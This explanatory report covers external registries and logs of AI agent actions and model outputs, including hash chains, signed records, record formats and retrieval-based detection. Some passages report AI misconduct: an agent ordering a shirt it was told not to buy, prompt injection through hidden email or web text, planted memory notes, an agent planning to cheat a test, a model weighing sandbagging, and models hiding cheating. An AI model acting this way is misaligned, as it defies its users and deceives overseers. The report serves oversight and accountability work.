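# External registries for AI outputs and agent actions: recording, verifying and using the evidence

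## What an external registry of AI activity is

An external registry is a durable record of what an AI model produced or what an AI agent did, held by someone other than the party whose activity it records. An AI agent is a system, today usually a language model with access to software tools, that carries out tasks with little supervision. An agent can book a flight that a chatbot would only suggest. The registry lets people outside the company that runs the system trace an output or action to its source, reconstruct an incident, or check over time how organisations use AI. Few such registries exist so far. Most of the techniques come from older fields, chiefly the time-stamping of documents and the public logs of website certificates that web browsers rely on.

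### A disputed purchase

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a customer who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it anyway. When the customer disputes the charge, the retailer can show that the order came through the customer's account, the company running the agent can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All of these records may be accurate, but none of them links the charge to the task.

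This can happen without any carelessness by the retailer. Many online services let a customer authorise an application once, then give it an access token, a piece of data that the service accepts as proof of permission. The customer may have approved that token weeks earlier, and it still works at the checkout. The restriction against buying stays in the systems of the company running the agent. Similarly, the customer's bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, as the payments news site PYMNTS reported in *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

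Who bears a financial loss can depend on these records. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the bank told customers in November 2026 that they are responsible for how their agents handle their money. A New York enforcement attorney argued in the panel coverage that AI providers should instead bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. If that view prevails, the company that would have to pay also holds the only log that contains the instruction.

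The argument about the shirt involves two separate problems, linkage and trust. Luitel's remedy for linkage is a task reference, a random label that travels with every request and appears in every company's records. This would work even if each company kept its own files. Trust is harder because whoever holds a record can change, lose or withhold it, and an outsider may have no way to tell. An external registry mainly addresses the trust problem. It would settle the argument about the shirt only if its records also shared a task reference.

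### The parties and what they can see

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out most of the division of roles below, but uses "deployer" for the operator and "user" for the person giving the instructions. Its scheme has no registry holder because the operators and the outside services keep the logs.

| Party | Part in the shirt purchase | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
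| Developer | Built the model or the software around it | Its own design and test results; nothing of the purchase, unless it also runs the agent |
| Operator | Runs the agent and serves it to the customer | The instruction, and everything the agent takes in and puts out |
| Owner | The customer, for whom the agent acts | The instruction, and whatever the operator chooses to display |
| Receiver | The retailer or the bank, whose service the agent calls | Requests to its own service, and its replies |
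| Registry holder | Keeps the external record | Whatever the other parties submit, which may be full records or only coded values |
| Investigator | A dispute team, regulator or court expert | What the other parties hand over afterwards |

One company often fills several of these roles, as OpenAI does by building and running ChatGPT Agent. Different companies can also fill them, as when Microsoft has served OpenAI's models inside its own products. The operator is best placed to observe the activity, but Chan and colleagues point out that it may choose not to store what it observes, out of respect for its customers' privacy.

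A person can also run an agent on private hardware. That person is then both owner and operator, and no intermediary company sees the agent's inputs and outputs. Receivers still see their part of the activity. Chan's own summary, also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, suggests that a bank could require a digital signature identifying the agent before giving it access.

### Records with similar names

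People use "log", "registry" and "database" loosely in this field, and the loose usage causes real confusion about what a given system could prove.

An **activity log** is a record of an agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls, and sometimes of its reasoning steps and use of memory. The operator usually keeps it privately, so even a detailed log is not an external registry, though its data is often used to build one.

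An **output registry** is a searchable store of a model's outputs, or of fingerprints of them. People use it to check whether a particular model produced a particular item, such as an image a newspaper has received. It would not help in the shirt case, where nobody disputes any wording. The registry is external only if someone other than the model's operator holds it.

A **public log of commitments** contains only short values, called commitments, that each fix a record's content without revealing it. The operator could publish a commitment to the customer's instruction when the task starts and disclose the instruction only if a dispute arises. The bank could then check that the two match. If everyone has lost the original instruction by then, the commitment is useless.

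An **incident database** collects reports of harms or near misses, written after the event. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) is one, despite its name. It merges 487 public disclosures of agent failures and vulnerabilities into deduplicated records, each with a source and a supporting quotation. It describes itself as a selected corpus, not a census of agent runs, so nobody can compute a failure rate from it. The shirt example would be included only if somebody had disclosed it publicly.

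Real-time monitoring means watching an agent's activity as it happens, usually with software, to flag or block a bad step. Chan and colleagues stress that it does not require anyone to collect or store logs. They compare it to a messaging app whose filter deletes abusive messages while the company keeps no chat history. In 2024, some cloud providers already sold language models with abuse monitoring on and logging off, although Google's version kept logs for 72 hours for practical reasons. A similar filter might well have stopped the shirt order at the checkout. But an operator that monitors its agents closely can still have no records to give an investigator a month later.

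### Hashes, signatures and where the idea came from

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, always gives 256 bits, whether the input is one word or a feature film. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

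Working backwards from a hash to an unknown input is also impractical, unless the input is easy to guess, as a short instruction is. Anyone could hash a few thousand likely shopping requests and look for a match. A commitment therefore usually includes a random value called a salt. With record $r$, salt $s$ and hash function $H$, the commitment is $c = H(s \,\|\, r)$, where the bars mean joining the two. Whoever holds $r$ and $s$ can reveal them later, and anyone can then recompute $c$.

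A digital signature instead shows which key signed a message. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, but anyone with the public key can check it, and the check fails if the message has changed. ChatGPT Agent signs every web request this way so that a website can confirm where the request came from. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was the only one of 30 widely used agents to do so at the end of 2025. A signature on the shirt order would establish which key signed it, but not whether the customer wanted the shirt.

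An append-only log is one to which people may add entries but in which they may never alter or delete any. On its own that is only a promise. A hash chain makes a breach detectable by computing each hash from the new record and the previous hash together:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

If someone changes record 3, $h_3$ no longer matches, and neither does any later hash. But a party that holds the entire chain can change record 3, recompute $h_3$ and every later hash, and present a chain that looks valid. The change can be detected only if someone outside that party has kept a copy of $h_3$ or a later hash from before the change.

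In 1991, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta of the research company Bellcore wanted to make it infeasible to back-date or forward-date a digital document, even with the collusion of the time-stamping service, and without exposing the document. They described this work in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*. A company called Surety has used their ideas since 1995. It publishes the current hash of its chain in the *New York Times*, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020). To rewrite its records unnoticed, Surety would have to replace the newspapers in every library. Modern public logs mostly arrange their hashes in a Merkle tree, a branching structure that lets a reader check one entry without downloading all the others.

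Ordinary audit logs, which record who opened a file or changed a setting, predate external registries of AI activity, and the organisation under scrutiny has generally held them itself. The practice of entrusting the record to an outsider is much older. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, traces it to Mesopotamian contracts of about 3000 BCE, which were written on clay tablets and witnessed by named third parties with their own seals.

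In 2024, Chan and colleagues applied these ideas to AI agents. They grouped agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used. An agent identifier is a label attached to an action that indicates which agent took it, and sometimes for whom; an operator might send one to the bank with each payment. They presented these measures as options and did not argue for adopting them immediately. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests something closer to a registry, an append-only ledger of agents' transactions and decisions, with hashed and chained entries, so that overseers can trace a harmful outcome back to the decision that caused it. Figuera's own proposal also stops the operator from writing the record, by having receivers sign receipts for the calls they get.

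### What a record has to contain depends on its purpose

Attribution means tying an action to the agent that took it and to the people responsible for that agent. A short record can be enough if it states which agent acted, for whom, what it did, when, and under what permission. The record has to identify the individual running copy, because a model's name is of little use when an operator is running thousands of identical copies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, calls for persistent identifiers that make this distinction.

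Investigating a failure requires much more. The same framework calls for logs of each agent's actions, its handoffs to other agents, its intermediate outputs and the relevant context, in enough detail to reconstruct the sequence that led to the failure. The agent that bought the shirt may have misread the instruction, hidden text on the retailer's page may have hijacked it, or the software around the model may have dropped the words "do not buy". A record of the order alone would not show which of these happened. Investigators of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, had to work through far more complicated sequences.

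Oversight involves examining many agents over a long time. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them and makes the hiring decision. Bias in its choices may become visible only in aggregate, perhaps after the agent is no longer in use. Records for oversight therefore have to last and be comparable between operators, but personal detail matters less, and summary counts may be enough. The records also have to be complete, which means that someone has recorded every relevant event and that a search returns every matching record. An investigator can work around a known gap, but a regulator who counts incidents from a log with unknown gaps will get a wrong number without knowing it.

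For all these purposes, a record is of little use if an interested party could have made it up. Figuera sets five requirements: neither the agent nor its operator can forge the record, the owner can verify it independently, those who store it cannot read it, it comes from a separate party who was present at the event, and the owner can retrieve it even when the agent is unavailable. Figuera found no existing system that meets all five, but this is weaker evidence against those systems than it sounds, because the requirements fit Figuera's own protocol rather closely. A regulator, for instance, might not want records that only the owner can read.

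### How far registries had come by late 2026

Operators usually hold the logs of what their agents do. Figuera wrote in May 2026 that every commercial product for tracking agents collects its data from inside the agent's software or the operator's infrastructure. Customers do not always get to see these logs. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 10 gave users detailed traces of the agent's actions, and 12 offered either no usage monitoring or only a notice when users reached a usage limit.

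The payments industry has moved fastest, probably because somebody has to bear the loss from each disputed charge. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) produces signed "mandates". One records the user's instructions to the agent and another confirms the specific purchase, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). Luitel notes that AP2 doesn't settle how long each company must keep this evidence or who bears the loss. Six banks have asked for an auditable record that runs from the customer's request, through the authority the customer granted, to what happened after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026) reports that the e-commerce company Shopify began in November to give merchants more evidence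 for contesting chargebacks (reversed card payments) on orders placed by agents.

There are many drafts and prototypes, and many of them are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, and that carry no endorsement from it. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (IETF, 2026) defines a record of a single agent action, whether completed, blocked or denied, and separates an attempt from an observed result. Another draft (IETF, 2026) describes current evidence as scattered among operator logs that outsiders cannot verify, audit chains that the operator controls, and receipts that cover only payment. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes working open-source code for a hash-chained audit trail that a vendor runs and its customer can verify. Like any hash chain, it needs somebody other than the vendor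 to hold a copy of the hashes.

American lawmakers and standards bodies have so far only partly addressed agents that work across organisations. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents authorised to act for a user to keep real-time records of what they do. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require a verifiable chain of evidence across the companies involved. The National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed in February to start with agents that work inside a single organisation and leave those from untrusted outside sources for later.

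Countersign, which the startup Action State launched in October 2026, is probably the closest thing to a third-party registry service. *Startup Action State launches tools for verifying interactions between AI agents* (Gillin, 2026) describes how it works. The parties to a transaction keep their own signed histories in the same Agent Action Capsule format and can submit a bundle of evidence. Countersign checks the bundle's cryptography and structure, signs its findings and enters them in its own public log. A free public witness separately establishes that a given state of the records existed by a certain time. Countersign does not certify that the claimed outcomes occurred or that the evidence is complete. In the shirt example, it could confirm that the operator's records are intact without detecting that the operator had left out the instruction not to buy.

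## Choosing what to record about an agent's actions

Someone has to decide what to record before the agent acts, because no later check can restore an unrecorded fact. It helps to start from the questions an investigator will ask: which agent acted, for whom, on what instruction, with what tool, and with what effect.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an Internet-Draft, describes a case in which all five matter. A user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The airline's log would probably show a valid booking. To claim a refund, the user has to find out which of the three agents dropped the requirement that the flight be cheap.

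They propose four types of record for this. An interaction record holds what people and agents told each other, including approvals and refusals. An action record describes what the agent did to an outside system, as that system observed it. A delegation record states who passed authority to whom, and with what limits. An authorisation transition record captures each change in what the agent may do, such as an approval that the user gives halfway through a task. Without that last type, an investigator who knows the agent's final permissions still can't tell whether it had them when it acted. Every record carries a trace identifier, which serves the same purpose as Luitel's task reference, and the identifier of the event that prompted it. The investigator can therefore work back from the ticket to the request.

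### What each kind of information can reveal

Those records establish what happened, but finding out why takes more information, some of which is never in the agent's log. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts causes into three kinds. System factors come from how developers built the agent: its training, its system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer sends with every request) or its scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors come from the task and its surroundings, such as a vague request or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting, though the term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

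They then match three categories of information to these causes.

| Category | What it includes | Causes it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, outside content, reasoning, outputs, scaffolding records, times and identifiers | All three kinds between them. User prompts and outside content point to context, scaffolding records to the system |
| System documentation and access | Versions, change logs, settings, sometimes access to the model itself | Mainly system factors. Settings and access also let investigators rerun the incident, which helps with all three |
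| Tool information | The tool's version, abilities, access requirements, state and errors | Contextual factors |

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model overly flattering, shows why the second category matters. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together caused the problem. Conversation logs would have shown the flattery, but only a change log would list the changes. Tool information can cover details missing from an agent's log. For example, if an agent works through a web browser, its log may consist of page snapshots, which may not show that the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

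Ezell and colleagues apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A malicious email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. They could tell from public information that Copilot's filters had stopped neither the email nor the leak, but not whether the model mistook the hidden text for a request from its user or recognised that it came from an outsider and complied anyway. These failures probably need different fixes.

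The scheme is based more on reasoning than on testing. It lists user prompts only as evidence of contextual factors, but showing that an agent misunderstood a request also requires the prompt.

### Which agent, exactly

Chan and colleagues propose attaching an agent identifier to everything an agent puts out, including its requests to outside services, whereas a watermark covers only text, images or audio. An identifier may show only that an AI agent is involved, or it may identify the product or the particular running copy. Knowing that an agent is involved may be enough for a website operator deciding whether to admit agents at all. An investigator needs to know which running copy acted, because two copies of the same system can have different tools and prompts.

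A record format can require the right field but define it ambiguously. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) requires an identifier for the agent "instance" but recommends that it survive restarts, and the sample value names a company's payment bot. An operator that copied the sample could give a thousand running copies the same name, and only the separate session identifier would distinguish them.

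Because a receiver sees only its own part of a task, Kühlewind and Birkholz propose sending the delegation chain with each request, for example "user-123, agent-42". The chain also shows every receiver who took part earlier, so they suggest that an organisation could replace it with an opaque code at its boundary. An investigator would then depend on whoever can decode it.

The chain breaks most easily when an agent starts sub-agents to handle parts of its task. If a sub-agent borrows its parent's access token, the receiver can identify only the parent. If it calls a service that drops the trace identifier, everything after that point looks like a new task. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts to work out what reports of attacks on agents should contain, recommends documenting the identity behind each tool call. If an agent acts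 with a user's own access rights rather than through a separate account, the receiver's log may show only the user. Sharif requires a separate session for each parallel path of work, with a delegation entry in the parent's session that points to the new one.

All of this relies on the parent agent's software reporting its sub-agents. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no methods existed for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. A log without a delegation entry is therefore weak evidence that the agent worked alone.

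### How much detail to keep

The fullest record keeps every token, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Its size depends on how the operator stores it, because an agent's software usually sends the model the history so far at every step. If each of $n$ steps adds $k$ tokens, saving the complete input every time stores

$$k + 2k + \dots + nk = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens, while saving only the additions stores $kn$. For 100 steps of 1,000 tokens, that is about 5 million against 100,000. The cheaper method fails if the software shortens or summarises the history along the way, unless it also records each edit. Pustozerova and colleagues want as much of this context saved as possible, since manipulated text may exist only briefly while the agent runs.

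Even a record of every token can be hard to interpret. A browser agent's log may show where on a page the agent clicked without showing that the "approve" button was there. Logging too many events can also make records hard to search. Greptime (2026), a database company, describes this problem in long conversations where every message was logged as a separate event.

Recording only tool calls takes far less storage. In the March 2026 version of the Agent Audit Trail, Sharif estimates 500 to 2,000 bytes per record, or about 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year for an agent that produces 10,000 records a day. But these records omit what the agent told people. If a support agent falsely tells a customer that a refund is on its way and makes no tool call, the false statement goes unrecorded.

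An operator can record even less by logging only significant actions, such as payments and deletions, but then has to know in advance which actions are significant. The EchoLeak case began when the assistant read an email. According to the introduction to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logging, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running.

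Summaries lose the most information. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined what pass-or-fail test results leave out. A coding agent that makes a small syntax error and one that deletes an entire branch of a project both count as one failure. In the logs they reviewed, some agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. Summaries can also make agents look less capable than they are. On a simulated airline help desk, errors and ambiguities in the tasks had understated leading agents' ability by nearly 50% on a strict measure of consistency. These findings come from tests, but a monthly count of "resolved" support cases would have the same weakness.

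For an agent that can spend money or change data, a reasonable compromise is to record every tool call in the registry and keep the full text elsewhere for a shorter time. Sharif's format works roughly this way. The audit record must contain hashes of inputs and outputs instead of the raw data, and operators who need the raw data must keep it in a separate system. Like any commitment, the hashes are useless once the raw data is gone.

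### Reasoning traces and memory

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and reading this trace is often the quickest way to find the cause of an action. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose trace contained a plan to cheat on a test by skipping checks of its code. A trace can also reveal reasoning that can't be inferred from the final result. Kirgis and colleagues describe OpenAI's o3 model considering whether to underperform on a test and then answering honestly.

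A trace is also model output, and it may leave out what drove the action. Ezell and colleagues cite 2023 research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always match the reasoning behind its answer, and a 2025 finding that penalising models for writing about cheating can lead them to hide the cheating. This evidence comes from older models, but it would be unwise to assume that the problem has gone away. An investigator can treat the trace as a lead and test it by rerunning the agent without the suspected input. The rerun requires the model version, settings and complete input, and probably several attempts, since the same model can act differently each time.

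The operator may not have the full trace, particularly if it rents its model from another company. Kühlewind and Birkholz include reasoning only where the model exposes it.

Memory creates a different difficulty. Many agents save notes for later tasks, so an attack may take effect weeks after it is made. If an attacker plants a false note in October and a customer's request calls it up in November, a log of the November session alone would show an agent acting on its own notes. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore recommend recording both reads and writes of memory. For this to work, the log must include the source of each write and the version the agent saw at each read. They also warn that a slow compromise of this kind could outlast the six months for which EU law requires certain logs to be kept. Their recommendations are expert judgement, and they acknowledge that relatively few attacks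 have yet been documented in real use.

### Three formats and their status

None of the three best-known formats is a finished standard for agents, and they serve rather different purposes.

The Agent Audit Trail is the most specific of these formats. Sharif's August 2026 version has twelve mandatory fields, including the agent, its version, the session, the type of action, the outcome and whether the software wrote the record before or after the action. For high-risk systems under EU law, an action that moves money needs one record before it and one after, so that an investigator can see that a permission check came first. The format has no field for the person the agent acts for, although an operator could add one to the free-form details. The worked example in the March version, a £500 transfer, has other gaps. Its six records show the amount only as a "cost estimate", include the recipient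 only in a hash, and contain no reply from the payment service. The format is still an individual's Internet-Draft and expires in February 2027 unless someone renews it. Sharif also describes ISO/IEC 24970, a logging standard, as a standard on lifecycle processes, so the draft's claims to match other standards need checking.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes shared field names for the data that engineers collect from running software. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to a model, and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the creation and running of agents. Both were labelled "Development" in spring 2026 and, according to Greptime, so was the whole set in May. The fields are still changing. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`,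 so anyone searching a year of logs may have to search under both names. Version 1.38 added details of tool calls.

ISO/IEC 24970 covers AI systems in general. It starts from triggers, the events that should cause an entry, and groups them into ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. The 2025 draft lists user requests, software errors, suspected attacks and drift in the model's behaviour, but has no separate heading for tool calls or handovers between agents. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the standard had reached its final draft but was not yet complete. In November, the German standards body DIN still listed it at that stage on its project page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

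An operator starting now could reasonably use OpenTelemetry's field names to collect data, and add the before-and-after records from Sharif and the "on behalf of" field from Kühlewind and Birkholz.

### One refund, field by field

Suppose a customer buys two lamps from an online shop for £42 each, one arrives broken, and the customer asks for a refund on that lamp. A front-desk agent hands the case to a refunds agent, which pays back £84. The table gives a full record of the refund and, for each field, the question nobody could answer if only that field were missing.

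| Field | Entry | Question lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 November 2026, 14:02:07 UTC | Did the refund come before or after a change in policy? |
| Agent | Refunds agent, running copy 7F3A | Which other refunds did this copy issue? |
| Version | Agent software 3.4; model version and settings | Would the same software do it again? |
| Acting for | The shop, at the request of customer 8812 | Whose authority did the agent use? |
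| Task and previous record | Task T-90, after handover R-204 | Which conversation led to this refund? |
| Delegation | Shop to front-desk agent to refunds agent; refunds only | Who gave the agent this job? |
| Instruction | Customer: "One of the two lamps arrived broken. Please refund it." Handover note: "Refund order 5521, broken lamp." | Was £84 the wrong amount? |
| Information read | Order 5521, two lamps at £42; refund policy 12 | Did the agent see the correct prices? |
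| Memory read | Note M-31, "For breakages, refund the whole order", saved on 9 October from another customer's chat | Where did the agent get the idea of refunding both lamps? |
| Reasoning | "The item is damaged, so a refund of £84 is due." | How did the agent justify the amount? |
| Permission | Refunds up to £100, checked before the call | Did the agent exceed its limit? |
| Tool and arguments | Payment service's refund tool, version 2; order 5521, £84, original card | Did the agent ask for £84, or did the tool double £42? |
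| Reply | Accepted, reference RF-301 | Did the agent know that the request had succeeded? |
| Effect | Linked entry from the payment service: £84 credited on 5 November | Did the money actually move? |
| Human approval | None | Did nobody approve it, or did nobody record the approval? |

The agent acted for both the customer, who made the request, and the shop, whose money it spent. A format with a single "user" field would omit one of them. If the record stored the arguments only as a hash, it would not show the £84 figure.

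Without a record of the instruction, the refund looks normal, because £84 is the price of the whole order. Losing the reasoning matters least in this case, because it doesn't mention the memory note. An investigator who relied on the reasoning would conclude that the agent had misread the order.

Removing the memory entry from the record is worse than having no explanation, because the shop would find another plausible one. The handover note is vague about how many lamps to refund, so the shop would probably blame the front-desk agent and rewrite its instructions, leaving note M-31 in place when the next customer reported a breakage.

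## Registering model outputs so they can be traced later

The shop that overpaid a refund could start from its own records. A newspaper that receives a photograph of a minister taking a bribe usually has only the file, with no task number or session to look up, and a teacher with a suspicious essay is in the same position. They have to search the registry using the item itself.

With an output registry, the company that runs the model can compare the newspaper's photograph with every output it has stored. A match is evidence that this model produced the photograph. Without a match, the company can't conclude that a person took it, because another company's model may have made it.

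### Three kinds of lookup

The simplest registry stores an ordinary hash of each output. The newspaper hashes the file it received and searches the registry for the same value. This is fast and almost never produces a false match, but any edit changes the hash, so the search fails if a messaging app has compressed the photograph again or a student has changed one word.

A perceptual fingerprint, by contrast, changes only slightly when someone makes a small change to an image or recording. Older image fingerprints, including Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Facebook's PDQ, divide a black-and-white copy of the picture into squares and measure the shading of each. They mostly still match after colour changes or added noise, but fail when someone crops the picture, because the squares no longer line up.

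Newer fingerprints use a neural network to describe what is in the picture. Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025) built one called DinoHash in *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*. An existing network turns the image into 768 numbers, a statistical step reduces these to 96 nearly independent numbers, and DinoHash keeps only the sign of each, which gives a 96-bit fingerprint. To compare two images, the registry counts how many bits agree and reports a match if the count reaches a threshold.

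Two unrelated images should agree on about 48 bits by luck. If the threshold is 80, the chance that a given unrelated pair passes is

$$P(M \ge 80) = \sum_{m=80}^{96} \binom{96}{m}\, 2^{-96} \approx 10^{-11}$$

where $M$ is the number of matching bits. That looks negligible, but a search makes one comparison for every stored image. Against a billion stored images, about 1% of unrelated photographs would match something. Against 100 billion, about 65% would. The formula also assumes that images differ at random, and two pictures of the same landmark don't, so real rates are probably higher.

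Singhi and colleagues tested DinoHash on a million AI-generated images. To imitate a screenshot, they cropped 20% from each side and compressed the result heavily. They then changed the brightness or contrast, or applied a blurring filter. In their hardest tests, they also erased a patch and laid text over the picture. On average, DinoHash's bit accuracy was 12% better than that of competing fingerprints and watermarks. They calculated the false-positive rates from the formula above instead of measuring them, so the test gives better evidence about missed matches than about false ones.

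For text, the third kind of lookup searches by meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a passage, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. With $\mathbf{q}$ as the embedding of the queried text and $\mathbf{y}_i$ as that of stored output $i$, the score is

$$\text{score} = \max_i \frac{\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{y}_i}{|\mathbf{q}|\,|\mathbf{y}_i|}$$

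and the registry reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. An identical text scores 1. This kind of search can survive new wording and reordered sentences. It can fail if the editor changes the content, and it can also match two people who independently wrote the same thing. A lower threshold catches heavier rewriting but produces more of these false matches.

### How well retrieval finds rewritten text

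*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) made searching stored outputs for text a serious proposal. To defeat other detectors, the researchers first built DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter model that rewrites whole paragraphs and can reorder their content. On text from GPT-2, heavy rewriting kept most of the meaning but cut detection of a watermark from 100% to 57.2%. It also cut detection by DetectGPT, which relies on the probability a language model assigns to the text, from 70.3% to 4.6%.

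"Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense" proposes that the company serving a model store everything it generates and let people search it. The researchers tested this on two databases of 15 million AI-generated passages each, one based on books from Project Gutenberg and one on Wikipedia. They had DIPPER, a paraphrasing model, rewrite 2,000 passages and set the threshold so that 1% of human-written passages would wrongly match. The search found 97.3% of the rewritten book passages and 80.4% of the Wikipedia ones. An unaltered output always matches its stored copy, whatever the size of the database.

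BM25, a much older search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight, gave better results than embeddings. In a smaller test that pooled 9,000 answers from three models, BM25 found 95.2% of the most heavily rewritten GPT-2 answers, and the embedding search found 75.4%. This is probably because names, numbers and technical terms survive paraphrasing. A registry for text should therefore probably use both methods.

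Matching becomes less accurate as a registry grows. Krishna and colleagues held the false match rate at 1%, so a larger database led to more missed matches. When the database grew from 1 million to 15 million entries, detection fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for books and from 90.0% to 80.4% for Wikipedia. They estimated that a service with 5 million queries a day would have almost 2 billion entries within a year. If detection kept falling by the same amount for each fifteenfold increase, it would be about 95% for books and 63% for Wikipedia at that size. This is a rough projection from very few points, but the gap between books and Wikipedia suggests that a registry's accuracy depends heavily on how much its entries resemble each other.

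No larger public test of text retrieval seems to have followed. Krishna and colleagues calculated that generating a billion responses would cost outsiders about $1 million, so they expected that only a provider could run such a test. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026) still lists retrieval and stored outputs as effective defences against paraphrasing, but bases this on earlier research. *FAID* (2025) searches a database of embeddings, but to help a classifier recognise unfamiliar generators, not to find the original output.

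The most relevant recent evidence comes from training data. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) measured how often passages in a deduplicated collection still have near-duplicates, as judged by their embeddings. The rate followed a predictable curve at first, then rose exponentially as the collection grew. If model outputs follow the same pattern, the projection above is too optimistic. Chatbot answers could contain even more near-duplicates than training text, since millions of people ask for similar things, such as cover letters.

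Retrieval is also weak against repeated paraphrasing. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) cites a result in which five successive rounds cut its accuracy by 75%. It was unclear whether the final texts kept their original meaning, and if they did not, rejecting them was arguably correct.

Storage is a smaller obstacle. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's text output in 2023 would take up 5 terabytes a month, about the capacity of a portable hard disk. Searching a month of it once would take 130 seconds on a laptop-class processor, and much less on a provider's machines.

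### How far to trust a match

Suppose a lookup finds 90% of the items that the model produced and wrongly matches 1% of the others, which is close to what Krishna and colleagues measured. Whether a given match is right also depends on the share of queried items that came from the model in the first place. With detection rate $d$, false-positive rate $f$ and share $p$, the probability is

$$P(\text{from the model} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

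If the model wrote 500 of 10,000 student essays (5%), the lookup matches 450 of those 500 and 95 of the other 9,500, so a match is right about 83% of the time (450 out of 545). If the model wrote 10 of 10,000 social network posts (0.1%), the lookup matches 9 of those 10 and about 100 of the rest, so a match is right only about 8% of the time.

The same tool can therefore be useful to a teacher but nearly useless to a platform that scans everything. For nine out of ten of the platform's matches to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Krishna and colleagues wrote that even 1% is probably too high in practice. Even when 83% of matches are right, a match is not enough to justify punishing a student, since about one accusation in six would be false.

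A failed search can also be evidence that the model did not write a text. In the essay example, the model wrote about 50 of the 9,455 unmatched essays, so the chance that it wrote a given one drops from 5% to 0.5%. The chance falls this far only if the registry is complete. If the provider had stored only half of its outputs, the lookup would find 225 of the 500 essays, and the chance that the model wrote a given unmatched essay would be nearly 3%.

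Unlike a detector that gives only a score, a registry links a match to a particular stored output. A reviewer can compare that output with the text being checked and see whether they share a whole argument or only a stock phrase. This should rule out many chance matches, but someone must be allowed to read the stored text.

### Watermarks and signed metadata

Two other techniques mark the output itself. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the words, pixels or sound that a matching detector can find. Signed metadata is a label that the issuer signs digitally and attaches to the file. The main standard for these labels comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group.

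| | Output registry | Watermark | Signed metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone has to keep | An entry for every output | The detector and its key | The signing key; nothing for each output |
| What defeats it | Heavy rewriting or editing, or a missing entry | Paraphrasing, and some kinds of image editing | A screenshot, or any app that strips metadata |
| Who can check | Whoever can search the registry | Whoever has access to the detector | Anyone with the file and suitable software |
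| What a positive result can give | The matching output, and when the model made it | The model or company behind it | Whatever the issuer wrote in the label |

OpenAI, which combines C2PA labels with Google's SynthID watermark, argues that watermarks can survive screenshots better than metadata, though metadata carries more information. Singhi and colleagues argue that watermarks often fail after screenshots, blurring or compression. However, they tested an older technique and Meta's Stable Signature, not SynthID, so their results don't settle whether OpenAI is right about its own system.

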